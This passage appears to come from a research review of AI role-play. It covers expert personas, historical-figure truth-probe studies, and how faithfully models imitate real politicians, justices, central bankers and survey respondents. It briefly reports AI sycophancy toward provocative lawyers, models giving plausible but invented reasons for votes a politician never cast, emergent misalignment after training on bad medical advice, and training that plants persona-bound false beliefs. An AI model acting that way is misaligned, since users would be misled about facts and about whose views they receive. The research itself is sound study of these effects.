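A few studies come closer to testing an expert role by changing a source's label or style. *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that social media posts about medicine seemed more credible when the person posting had "Dr." or "MD" in their display name.

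The same may not hold for AI. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, compared ChatGPT with an "AI nurse", described to participants as a custom system trained on credible medical data. Participants trusted the two about equally. Each person saw only one, so a direct comparison might have made the label matter more. ChatGPT's familiarity may also have made up for its lack of a medical title. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, reports an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people found a text less persuasive when it was labelled as the work of an "AI expert" rather than a human expert. That comparison doesn't show whether the label "AI expert" is more persuasive than plain "AI".

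Readers may respond more to professional style than to a label. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India read conversations with two medical chatbots. Some thought one seemed more like a real doctor because it prescribed a medicine with an impressive name. One participant found the other less believable because it offered patients more options than a typical Indian doctor would. The style that sounds professional may therefore vary between groups of readers.

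In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot showed users its "thinking" in the style of an expert. Some participants said this made them trust its suggestions and feel more willing to follow them, but others found it robotic or uncaring. These are individual comments, so they don't show how often the expert style raised trust.

An authoritative source can make people more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers in India. In cases with a clear right answer, the workers followed 84.7% of the chatbots' correct advice and 58.7% of the incorrect advice overall. When a chatbot was presented as coming from the health department, they followed 90.5% of its correct advice and 9.1% of the incorrect advice. The study attributes this to an interface that slowed the workers down. The difference was statistically significant (p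 = 0.030), but the percentages could come from very small counts, such as 19 of 21 correct answers and 1 of 11 incorrect ones.

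## What happens inside the model when it plays a historical figure

The experiments so far looked mostly at what models write under a role. Researchers can also examine a model's activations to see whether a role changes what the model represents as true. Historical figures suit this test because they held many beliefs that later proved wrong. Physicists of Charles Darwin's time thought light traveled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. A model playing Darwin should say that the aether exists, although it has learned from modern texts that it does not.

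The main study here tested named personas, unlike almost all the research above. It used ten real historical figures and five unnamed period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

### Two accounts of role-play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) treat everything a chatbot says as the speech of a character. A model trained on a vast range of text can continue a conversation as many different characters, and the conversation so far narrows down which ones fit. On this account, there is no true voice behind the characters, so it makes little sense to say the model itself believes anything.

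Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it names France, the winners in 2018. They describe the model as playing a knowledgeable assistant from the standpoint of 2018, whereas a person who gave the same answer would be sincerely mistaken.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to current AI assistants, comparing a language model to an author who has learned to write many characters. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users normally talk to. Marks and his colleagues think it is reasonable to discuss a character's beliefs, even if the model has none of its own.

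The comparison with an author separates two kinds of error. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. Marks and colleagues also imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about those up to 2020. If the model switches to Bob for a question about the 2024 Olympics, it will fail to answer, even though it has stored the information and neither persona is lying.

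Both accounts fit the earlier point that a role can't add to what a model has stored. Shanahan and colleagues say that a model's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its characters, so an expert role could draw on knowledge that the default assistant leaves unused. A Darwin role could instead keep modern facts out of the answers without removing them from the model. It is unclear from either account whether the model's internal representation of truth would match what the character believes or what the author knows.

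*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model whose belief depended on its persona. The researchers trained the model on documents which said that "Qwen3" believed a certain claim even though the claim was false. Afterwards, the model acted as if it believed the claim only when its system prompt called it Qwen3. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompt.

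### How a truth probe works

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a historical figure changes a model's representation of truth. They used Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main tests on the smaller Qwen3 8B. Their main tool was a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. It works as follows:

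1. The researchers give the model 800 true and 800 false statements and record its activations at the last token of each.
2. They fit a weight to each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones.
3. They give the model new statements, with and without a persona, and apply the same weights.

The result for each statement is a score:

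score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A higher score means that the activations look more like those for true statements. Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so the researchers also rescaled some of them:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

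On this calibrated scale, an ordinary false statement scores about 0 and an ordinary true one about 1.

The researchers probed Llama at layers 30 and 56. The probes were trained on plain text, but the persona tests used a chat format. In that format, the probe at layer 56 still scored a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time. Probes at layers 24 to 30 did no better than chance, so the layer 30 results deserve less weight.

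### Fifteen personas and their mistakes

The ten historical figures were Herodotus, Thucydides, Ibn al-Haytham, Niccolò Machiavelli, Ada Lovelace, Charles Darwin, Nikola Tesla, Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Richard Nixon. The five period types were an Athenian chronicler, an Abbasid philosopher, a Renaissance advisor, a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. The four most important kinds look like this for Darwin:

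| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between falsehoods the figure believed and falsehoods on similar topics that the figure did not believe. If playing a role raised the probe's truth scores for all falsehoods, scores for both kinds would rise. If scores rise only for the falsehoods the figure believed, the model's representation has moved toward the figure's view of the world.

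Half of the beliefs in each set were about the figure's own field, and half were general beliefs of the period. A model chose them, so they aren't a record of what each person thought, and the study can't show how well an imitation matches the real person's views.

Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model a persona in four ways:

- Prompting used a system prompt that described the character's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
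- In-context examples were up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life, placed before the test. They never named the figure.
- Fine-tuning trained the model further on 300 answers written in character. The persona prompt stayed in place during the tests.
- Character training was a longer process. The model learned to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character's voice and worldview, and then trained on descriptions of itself in that role.

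### What the model said when challenged

Prompting was enough to make Llama take on the identity. An AI judge read 25 replies per persona to questions about the character's name, birthplace, period, occupation and the most important person in their life. Llama answered as the character 100% of the time with the prompt, 98.4% after fine-tuning and 50.4% with the 32 examples, which worked much better for famous figures than for obscure ones. For open-ended answers, the judge rated fit with the character at 87 out of 100 after fine-tuning and 59 with prompting.

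Other models may not take on a persona so easily. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) tested how firmly models hold on to four personas: Marie Curie, Joseph Stalin and the fictional Voldemort and Darth Vader. With GPT-4.1, a two-sentence prompt made the model claim to be Stalin or Voldemort at least as firmly as fine-tuning did. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept its usual identity. The study didn't use truth probes, and a firm claim to be someone doesn't show that the model has adopted that person's beliefs.

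Sturgeon and colleagues therefore also challenged the model's claims. They inserted a falsehood that the figure believed into the conversation as if the model had said it, then responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge decided whether the model defended the claim, withdrew it, hedged or gave an incoherent reply, and only a clear defense counted.

Llama defended 14.2% of these falsehoods after fine-tuning and 62.3% after character training. The rate rose steadily from the lightest method to the heaviest, so it was lower with prompting than with fine-tuning, but the paper shows the prompting result only in charts.

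While playing Darwin, the fine-tuned model backed down when challenged about the aether. It said "I confess I am no physicist" and that it regretted having spoken with such certainty. This could be good acting, since the real Darwin might have done the same and the persona prompt described a modest man who would admit uncertainty.

The fine-tuned model defended 64.9% of the figure's beliefs that are still considered true, but a much smaller share of the figure's false beliefs. Modesty can't easily explain this difference. A faithful imitation should defend both kinds about equally often, since the figure couldn't tell which beliefs later science would overturn. The difference suggests that the model's modern knowledge affected how it played the role. The model didn't ignore the role either, because it defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods that the figure would have rejected.

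### What the probe showed under a prompt

To measure how the role affected the truth probe, Sturgeon and colleagues calculated a protection gap:

protection gap = change for falsehoods the figure believed − change for falsehoods the figure would have rejected

The gap can be positive even if both scores fall. At layer 30, the prompt lowered the average score by 0.91 for falsehoods the figures believed and by 1.88 for falsehoods they would have rejected, a gap of +0.97. It also lowered the score for simple true statements by 2.38. The prompt therefore lowered the scores for the figures' false beliefs less than it lowered the others, but it didn't make those beliefs look true.

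The more reliable layer 56 also showed positive gaps, in uncalibrated probe units:

| Method | Uncalibrated protection gap | Personas with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 in-context examples | +0.46 | 15 of 15 |
| Prompting | +0.86 | 15 of 15 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.93 | 15 of 15 |
| Character training | +0.56 | 14 of 15 |

These units have no fixed points for "false" and "true", so a gap of +0.86 doesn't mean that a falsehood moved 86% of the way toward truth. On Qwen, the researchers report a calibrated gap for prompting of only +0.033 on the scale from 0 to 1. That gap was positive for nine of the 15 personas, when chance alone would give about seven or eight.

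Some of the gap may come from adding any text at all. Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the 32 biographical examples with other material and measured the gap on Llama at layer 30. It was +0.88 with the matching biography, +0.67 with a mixture of facts from other personas' lives, and about +0.35 with general encyclopedia facts. On Qwen, the replacement texts produced no positive gap. They tested only the in-context examples this way, so we don't know how much of the prompting gap a neutral prompt would also produce.

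The same experiment allows a rough comparison between real people and period types. With the matching examples, the average gap on Llama was +0.90 for the ten historical figures and +0.82 for the five types. On Qwen, the gap was larger for the types (+1.33) than for the figures (+1.10). Playing a specific person rather than a type seems to have made little difference, but the examples left out the figures' names, so this doesn't test the effect of a famous name.

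### What further training changed

Fine-tuning produced the largest gap in uncalibrated scores, but it hardly moved the scores for the figures' mistakes toward true. On Llama, the average calibrated score for those mistakes rose by 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements from the same period that are still considered true.

Character training had a clearer effect. The table below gives calibrated protection gaps, which the researchers measured with a new probe for each trained model. These gaps aren't comparable with the uncalibrated ones above.

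| Model and method | Calibrated protection gap | Figure's falsehoods defended | Figure's falsehoods used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuning | −0.03 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama, character training | +0.20 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | +0.05 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen, character training | +0.09 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

For the last column, the model answered a follow-up question that depended on the false claim. A character-trained model usually reasoned as if the claim were true.

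On Llama, character training also lowered the probe scores of modern truths that the figure would have rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. The model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before training. Prompting and fine-tuning caused no significant drop in these scores. So a prompted model could speak as someone who had never heard of continental drift, with no clear sign that it represented the idea as less true.

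The direction of character training's effect is consistent, but its size depends on the probe, so the exact figure means little. Llama's gap at layer 56 was +0.20, but it was +0.04 with the original model's probe and calibration, and +0.39 with the original probe weights and a recalibrated scale.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models on bad medical advice. Such training is known to make models endorse harmful claims on many other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In Llama, the calibrated scores of falsehoods that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of all the falsehoods in the test. This shows that the probe can detect a substantial change, so the small changes under role-play are less likely to be due to an insensitive probe.

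### When a role does change the probe's reading

A conversation can affect a truth probe much more than a short prompt did in these tests. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B scripts of conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one script the model claimed to be conscious, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Neither role was a professional expert or a real person.

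The researchers used yes-or-no questions and measured how strongly a probe separated the correct answer from the incorrect one. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the probe reversed and scored the incorrect answers as more factual. Its readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, but it still got 95% of general factual questions right.

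The researchers had tried to prevent such a reversal. An earlier probe's readings had also reversed when they told the model it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers, which suggested the probe was tracking the expected answer rather than the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the later probe's training data, but the role-play conversations still reversed its readings.

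Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than changed beliefs. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched with each speaker. Stories the model had supposedly written at a user's request had much less effect than conversations in which it played a part. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed little, so larger models may be more susceptible.

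The type of role may explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found smaller effects. In the Gemma conversations, the model had already argued for the claims in question, while a prompt that describes Darwin doesn't need to mention the aether. A long conversation with a historical persona about its mistaken theories might therefore change the probe's readings more than the opening prompt does, but neither study tested this.

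Stating a falsehood in the prompt can also cause a probe to misclassify it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Ordinary truth probes tended to classify these claims as true, and the model used them in related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. But it often abandoned them when another model argued against them. A high probe score therefore doesn't mean that a model will keep asserting a claim when challenged.

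These results make it hard to equate a probe's score with belief. As Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, a probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds or how well it fits the surrounding text. Their probe was not just detecting what Darwin would say, because the activation pattern that separated what a figure would accept from what the figure would reject was almost unrelated to the probe's pattern for truth (cosine similarity −0.003). But the probe could still have been detecting plausibility, since an old scientific theory often sounds more reasonable than an invented error.

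### What this means for expert knowledge

The study by Sturgeon and colleagues suggests that a persona prompt changes what a model says far more than its representation of truth. The model would then be like an author who knows the right answer but writes a character who doesn't. If a historical persona gives a doubtful answer, asking the same question without the role may produce the modern answer.

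The study doesn't show whether playing an expert can help a model answer correctly where the ordinary assistant would make a mistake, which is what people who use expert roles hope for. It tested figures whose beliefs were wrong on subjects where the model already had the right information. The researchers also didn't ask the model to state its confidence. Stated confidence depends on partly separate components of the model, so a role could make the model sound surer without changing the probe's readings.

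A truth probe could improve the recall test suggested earlier, which compares a role with neutral text. The test would use only questions that the model answers incorrectly without a role, even though the probe scores the correct answer as true. Comparing a Marie Curie prompt with "You are a physicist" would also show whether her name adds anything beyond her profession.

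## Imitating real people: plausible answers and faithful ones

The tests on historical figures didn't check the imitations against the real people's records. Politicians, judges and central bankers leave speeches and votes, which researchers can use to measure fidelity, or how closely a model's answers match the views of the person it is imitating.

An imitation can succeed by sounding like the person, reproducing views the person has published, or predicting the person's answer to a new question. In most of the experiments below, models imitated real individuals rather than job titles, though some experiments withheld the person's name and some used private individuals. Models often sound convincing, but the evidence that they can predict new answers is much weaker, especially when they are given little besides a name.

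### What each kind of success shows

An answer sounds like someone when it matches their vocabulary, tone and typical arguments, and readers usually judge how well it does. A convincing answer can still express a view the person rejects.

Researchers test whether a model reproduces a person's published views by comparing its answers with the person's books, speeches or interviews. A model can pass by recall, either from its training or from documents in the prompt. In the test by Kassis, even a plain keyword search could answer most of the questions. Recall is enough to tell a user what an economist has written about tariffs, but it doesn't show that the model can work out what the economist would think about something else.

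Researchers can test whether an imitation is faithful by having the model predict an answer it has never seen, either because the person gave it after the model's training data ended or because the researchers kept it private. The question should also be new in substance. A politician who has opposed ten similar bills will probably oppose the eleventh, so predicting that vote takes little more than recall.

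Even a correct prediction may reflect nothing specific to the individual. Economists agree on many questions, and most legislators usually vote with their party. A fair test therefore compares the imitation with simple guesses, such as the usual view in the person's field or party, or whatever the person did last time. It also needs a realistic upper limit on accuracy, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

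### When 70% is barely better than a guess

Suppose researchers ask an economist 100 new yes-or-no questions. The economist shares the usual view among economists on 68 and dissents on 32. A program that always gives the usual view would score 68% for matching the economist's answers. Two imitations of the economist each score 70%, but in very different ways.

| Method | Right where the economist agrees with the field (68 questions) | Right where the economist dissents (32 questions) | Total |
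|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Imitation A | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Imitation B | 50 | 20 | 70 |

Imitation A nearly copies the usual view, departing from it only six times. Imitation B departs from it 38 times and is right in 20 of those cases, or 53%. If it had chosen where to dissent at random, about 32% would have been right, so it seems to have learned something about the economist. But it also attributes 18 unusual opinions to an economist who doesn't hold them.

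Neither imitation clearly beats the usual view. A correctly answers four questions that the usual view gets wrong, but misses two that the usual view gets right. For B, the counts are 20 and 18. Both differences could easily be luck. If the same proportions held in a larger test, the two-point lead would become statistically significant at about 600 questions for A and 3,600 for B.

Suppose the economist would repeat only 80 of the 100 answers if asked again a few weeks later. The useful range of scores then runs from 68%, which a model would get by always giving the majority view, to 80%. An imitation that scores 70% has covered a sixth of that range. The 32 dissents are the best test of the imitation, because a model can report what most economists think without a named persona.

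### Politicians on television

In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took questions from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC debate program. ChatGPT answered each question in the role of a named guest who had answered it on air. Half of the guests were politicians, and the others included business people, journalists and medical experts. A representative sample of 948 people in the UK then rated real and imitated answers.

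When participants saw one answer at a time, they rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The average ratings differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66). When participants saw both answers side by side, the difference fell to d = 0.22. They paid some attention to who was speaking, since they rated a real answer as less authentic when the researchers attributed it to a random guest.

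The imitations' more polished wording may explain much of the result. When shown one at a time, the imitations had an even larger lead on coherence (1.25) and relevance (1.23). The guests had spoken live and under pressure, while ChatGPT wrote tidy prose that stayed close to the question.

The imitations also used phrases such as "I think" much less often than the real guests (d = −1.05), so a reader would see a politician's supposed views with less hedging than the politician used. The study didn't compare these answers with answers ChatGPT gave without playing a role, so the persona may not be the cause.

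Participants judged about half of the real answers to differ in content from the imitations, and about a third to be similar. Imitations closer in content to the real answer weren't rated as noticeably more authentic. An imitation can differ from the real answer and still be faithful, because a politician can make several points about the same topic. Still, these authenticity ratings are a poor guide to fidelity. Readers could come away with a false idea of a politician's position, whether or not the politician had agreed to the imitation.

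### A philosopher and nine justices

Experts on a person's work are harder to fool. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, they asked people to pick out Dennett's answer from among four of the model's, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

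Experts on Dennett's work identified his answer 51% of the time, far below the 80% the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%, and ordinary participants were near chance. The experts were still about four times as likely to choose Dennett's answer as any particular imitation, since they chose each machine answer about 12% of the time on average.

The experiment tested whether people could recognize Dennett's answer, not whether he would have agreed with the machine's answers, some of which misstated his views. It also used an early model that had been given extra training, so it provides little evidence about how a one-line prompt affects a current model.

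In a more recent test, *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models play named US Supreme Court justices and question lawyers, as practice for real hearings. People often found the questions realistic, and the questions covered many of the legal issues raised in the actual hearings. But the models asked a narrower range of questions than the real justices did, a fault that a realistic voice can hide.

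The researchers also changed some of the lawyers' remarks so that a lawyer broke courtroom etiquette, made a political provocation or began arguing for the other side. A real justice would object, but the models showed sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the other speaker. Someone who saw only one ordinary question could not notice this.

### Fooling people who know the person

Acquaintances can judge whether an imitation gets personal details right. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted by text for three minutes at a time with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person. The models imitated 12 people, none chosen for expertise. After each chat, participants judged whether they had been talking to the human or an AI.

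| Who was chatting | Chats in which participants said "human" |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 5.4% |
| o1 with a prompt | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on 500 examples | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on 4,000 examples | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on the fullest message history | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

Every model in the table could also look up memories compiled from the person's messages. The real people passed only 70.5% of the time, which is a better standard for the models than 100%. If participants had guessed at random, the models and the real people would all have passed about half the time.

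Prompting did badly here even though each prompt included a sample of 15 to 38 messages. The prompted models wrote too formally or too enthusiastically. ChatGPT had convinced strangers with a prompt when it imitated public figures' debate answers, but a formal or enthusiastic tone is less likely to be a mistake there than in a casual chat with a friend.

Shi and colleagues separated style from personal knowledge with two kinds of conversation topic. General topics, such as a debate about pineapple on pizza, require little knowledge of the person, while personal topics, such as their favorite vacation, require a lot. Without the memories, the best-trained Llama model scored about 3.5 out of 7 for seeming human on both kinds. With them, its rating rose to 4.17 on personal topics and fell to 3.19 on general ones. This would be consistent with the memories supplying facts but not style, although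 both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Central bankers on the record

Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, tested all three kinds of success with simulated central bankers. They used GPT-4o mini to build named personas for 17 of the 19 members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate. Each persona had the member's official biography and could retrieve statements from that member's speeches, testimony and meeting transcripts.

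The researchers first checked whether the personas sounded like the members. They used a classifier to identify which of the 17 had produced an answer. It was right 13% of the time when the personas had only a biography and 48% when they also had three relevant statements, compared with about 6% by chance. They used another classifier to distinguish a persona's completion of a sentence from the member's own. Its score, where 0 means no ability to tell them apart, fell from about 0.5 with only a biography to 0.23 with three statements. Two samples of the same member's real statements scored 0.15.

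Next, the researchers ranked the members from doves, who tend to favor lower interest rates, to hawks, who tend to favor higher ones. They compared this with a ranking based on news coverage. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.63 whether they used the personas' answers or a simple average of each member's past statements, so having the model play the members did not improve the match.

Predicting the committee's decisions took several steps:

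1. The personas answered 30 questions about monetary policy after reading current figures for inflation, unemployment and interest rates.
2. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers and measured whether it was closer to typical hawkish or dovish statements.
3. The researchers averaged the results across members to get an index.
4. A classifier, fitted to earlier meetings, used the index to predict whether the committee would raise, hold or cut the rate.

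| Method | Correct decisions at 32 meetings, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|
| Always predict "hold" | 47% |
| Ask each persona to vote | 53% |
| Use retrieved statements without the personas' answers | 56% |
| Persona index | 69% |
| Repeat the previous decision | 78% |

The index beat several alternatives but did worse than assuming the committee would repeat its last decision. That rule fails whenever the committee changes course, which happened seven times. The index predicted two of those changes but missed all six cuts. Asking the personas to vote, the most natural way to use them, was barely better than always predicting "hold".

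The model's training data ended in late 2023, so it may already have known the results of earlier meetings. On later meetings, the index was no more accurate than always predicting "hold". Meeting transcripts become public only after about five years. When Helm and Dassori let the personas use them early, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%, which shows how easily a test can leak information.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the committee's debate and votes, and scored even higher. It was 93.75% accurate on meetings in 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. Repeating the previous decision would have given the right direction at 12 of the 16.

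Both studies scored predictions of the committee's decision rather than of each member's vote. Members rarely dissent formally, so a system could predict the decision well without reproducing any member's views accurately.

### Legislators and the party line

The European Parliament allows a more direct test because it publishes how each member votes in roll calls. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) asked models to vote as each of 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. The prompts included speeches by representatives of the political groups, with names and parties removed. The Llama models' training data ended before the first of these votes.

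About 77% of the real votes were in favor, so a program that always voted "for" would usually be right. Instead of simple accuracy, the researchers used weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that also counts how well a method identifies votes against and abstentions. Always voting "for" scored 0.666, while the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.793.

The researchers then measured the value of a name, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B:

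| What the prompt said about the member | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name, party, group, country, age, gender and birthplace | 0.728 |

Giving the model only a member's name worked only slightly better than always predicting a vote "for". Adding the member's national party provided most of the remaining improvement. This small model had little information about many of the members, and it might do better with famous politicians. But the result suggests that much of its success came from information about how parties vote rather than how individual members think.

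To show more than that, an imitation would have to be more accurate than a rule that gives every member their party's usual vote. The study mainly compared the imitations with the overall majority instead. The best model's imitations voted against their parties almost as often as real members do, but this doesn't show that they did so on the same votes as the members they were imitating. Imitation B also dissented about as often as the economist did, but almost half of its dissents were wrong.

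Accuracy was lowest for groups on the far left and far right. Imitations of members of these groups also changed their votes more often when the researchers replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite. Without a persona, the models mostly voted like the center-left, so they may have been less able to stay in a role far from that position.

Kreutner and colleagues also found that the models sometimes gave plausible reasons, with details from a politician's life, for a vote the politician hadn't cast. A reader who saw only the explanation could easily believe it.

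*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) used tweets generated in the style of individual members to predict their votes. It also estimated how likely members were to cross party lines. Votes against the party test an imitation better than party-line votes, which can usually be predicted from a member's party alone.

### Judges without their names

Withholding the person's name can reduce how much a model relies on recall. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models predict how US Supreme Court justices would answer the main legal question in 110 cases. Instead of a name, the models received a profile of each justice, built beforehand from the justice's past opinions. The profile covered 14 aspects of legal philosophy, such as whether the justice leaned toward natural law or legal positivism.

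For each case, the models made one prediction for the author of the Court's opinion and another for the author of the dissent. The two justices had given opposite answers. Without a profile, the two prompts are identical, so a model's accuracy has to be 50%. With profiles, ten recent models averaged 61.7%, ranging from 51.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 71.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The average does not show how strongly the models tended to side with the Court. Without a profile, they gave the Court's answer 91% of the time and predicted the dissenter's view only 9% of the time. Profiles raised their accuracy on dissenters to 41%, compared with 83% for the justice who wrote the Court's opinion.

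The models may still have recognized some cases from the facts and recalled who won, since the cases date from no later than June 2025. The profile could also have revealed whether a justice was broadly liberal or conservative. Comparing the models' predictions with guesses based only on that division would show how much the models had learned about individual justices.

No published study appears to have scored a model playing named economists against their recorded answers. Such a test could use polls from the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly surveys a panel of prominent economists and publishes each member's answers by name. The economists also rate their own confidence, so the test could also show whether an imitation sounds surer than the person it imitates.

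### Agents built from interviews

The strongest evidence that AI models can predict individuals' answers comes from ordinary people rather than experts. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also completed surveys, games with real money and several experiments, then repeated the main measures two weeks later.

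A model then received information about one participant at a time and predicted that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The researchers removed the target answers and closely overlapping questions. Since the participants weren't public figures, the model had to rely on the information in the prompt. The figures below come from a 2026 revision that used Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns are calculated from the averages.

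| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy as a share of retest accuracy | Gap closed between the most common answer and the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Person's own short description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

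The first version of this work became known for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this meant that the agents matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later, not that the agents got 85% of answers right. By the same measure, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% in the newer version, without using any information about individuals. The last column gives a better idea of what the interviews added.

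Simulations given both interviews and survey answers matched the participant 73% of the time, more often than they matched a generic simulation with no information about the person (64%). Simulations given only demographics matched the generic simulation more often (75%) than the participant (61%).

Some of the success came from finding answers in the transcripts. The interviews stated the answer to about one scored question in ten and contained enough to infer it for about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A conventional statistical model also reached 72.6% accuracy using demographics and other survey answers, but it had to be trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

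The interviews didn't help predict choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with an interview and 0.27 with demographics. Guessing the average choice for everyone also gave an error of 0.28. A person's account of their values may be enough to predict what they will say in a survey but not what they will do with money.

### Does more detail help?

In the interview study, detail about the person's life and opinions helped, but a short self-description did not. Even when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

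Longer descriptions of the European legislators had mixed effects. The researchers compared a short list of facts about each legislator with a summary of the legislator's Wikipedia article. When the models reasoned before voting, the summary lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 0.793 to 0.779 but raised the score of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 0.670 to 0.697. A biography may contain little about the proposal under debate, and the larger models may have needed less background.

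The other evidence on detail concerns groups of people rather than named individuals. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used records of people's behavior in economic games to predict how other people would play under new rules. Profiles with a single well-chosen trait worked about as well as complete ones, but some traits made the predictions worse than using no profile.

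Details that a model makes up can be especially misleading. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, simulated US presidential elections with several types of persona. The simplest used only census information, such as age, sex, race and state, and came closest to the real results. As models wrote more of the description, the simulated voters moved left. In one simulation of the 2024 election, the Democrats won every state when the most detailed personas were used.

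A persona can also change a model's answers a lot without making them more accurate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared small open models before and after further training. The version that responded more strongly to personas sometimes matched real survey answers less well. Most of this disadvantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted how extreme its probabilities were, but it still made mistakes about which groups were more likely to give a certain answer.

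These results suggest that a model will imitate a named economist better if the prompt includes the economist's own statements on related questions than if it asks the model to write a vivid biography first. The statements are evidence of the economist's views, while the biography may add only the model's assumptions about what such a person would think.

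## Honesty when a model speaks as a professional or a real person

A model that imitates a real person can mislead users about who is advising them, even if it matches that person's views closely. A model that plays an unnamed professional can also mislead them. For example, a model playing a surgeon may describe operations it never performed. The best evidence on unnamed roles is an audit of four generic expert roles. For named people, the main evidence is Grammarly's Expert Review, a commercial product that its owner withdrew in March 2026 after writers objected to the use of their names.

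### Do models in professional roles say they are AI?

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested whether models still acknowledge being an AI when a prompt gives them a profession. The sixteen models were open-weight (anyone can download their parameters) and ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model had 50 conversations in each of six conditions. In the two neutral conditions, the system prompt was empty or described an AI assistant. In the other four, it gave the model the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician.

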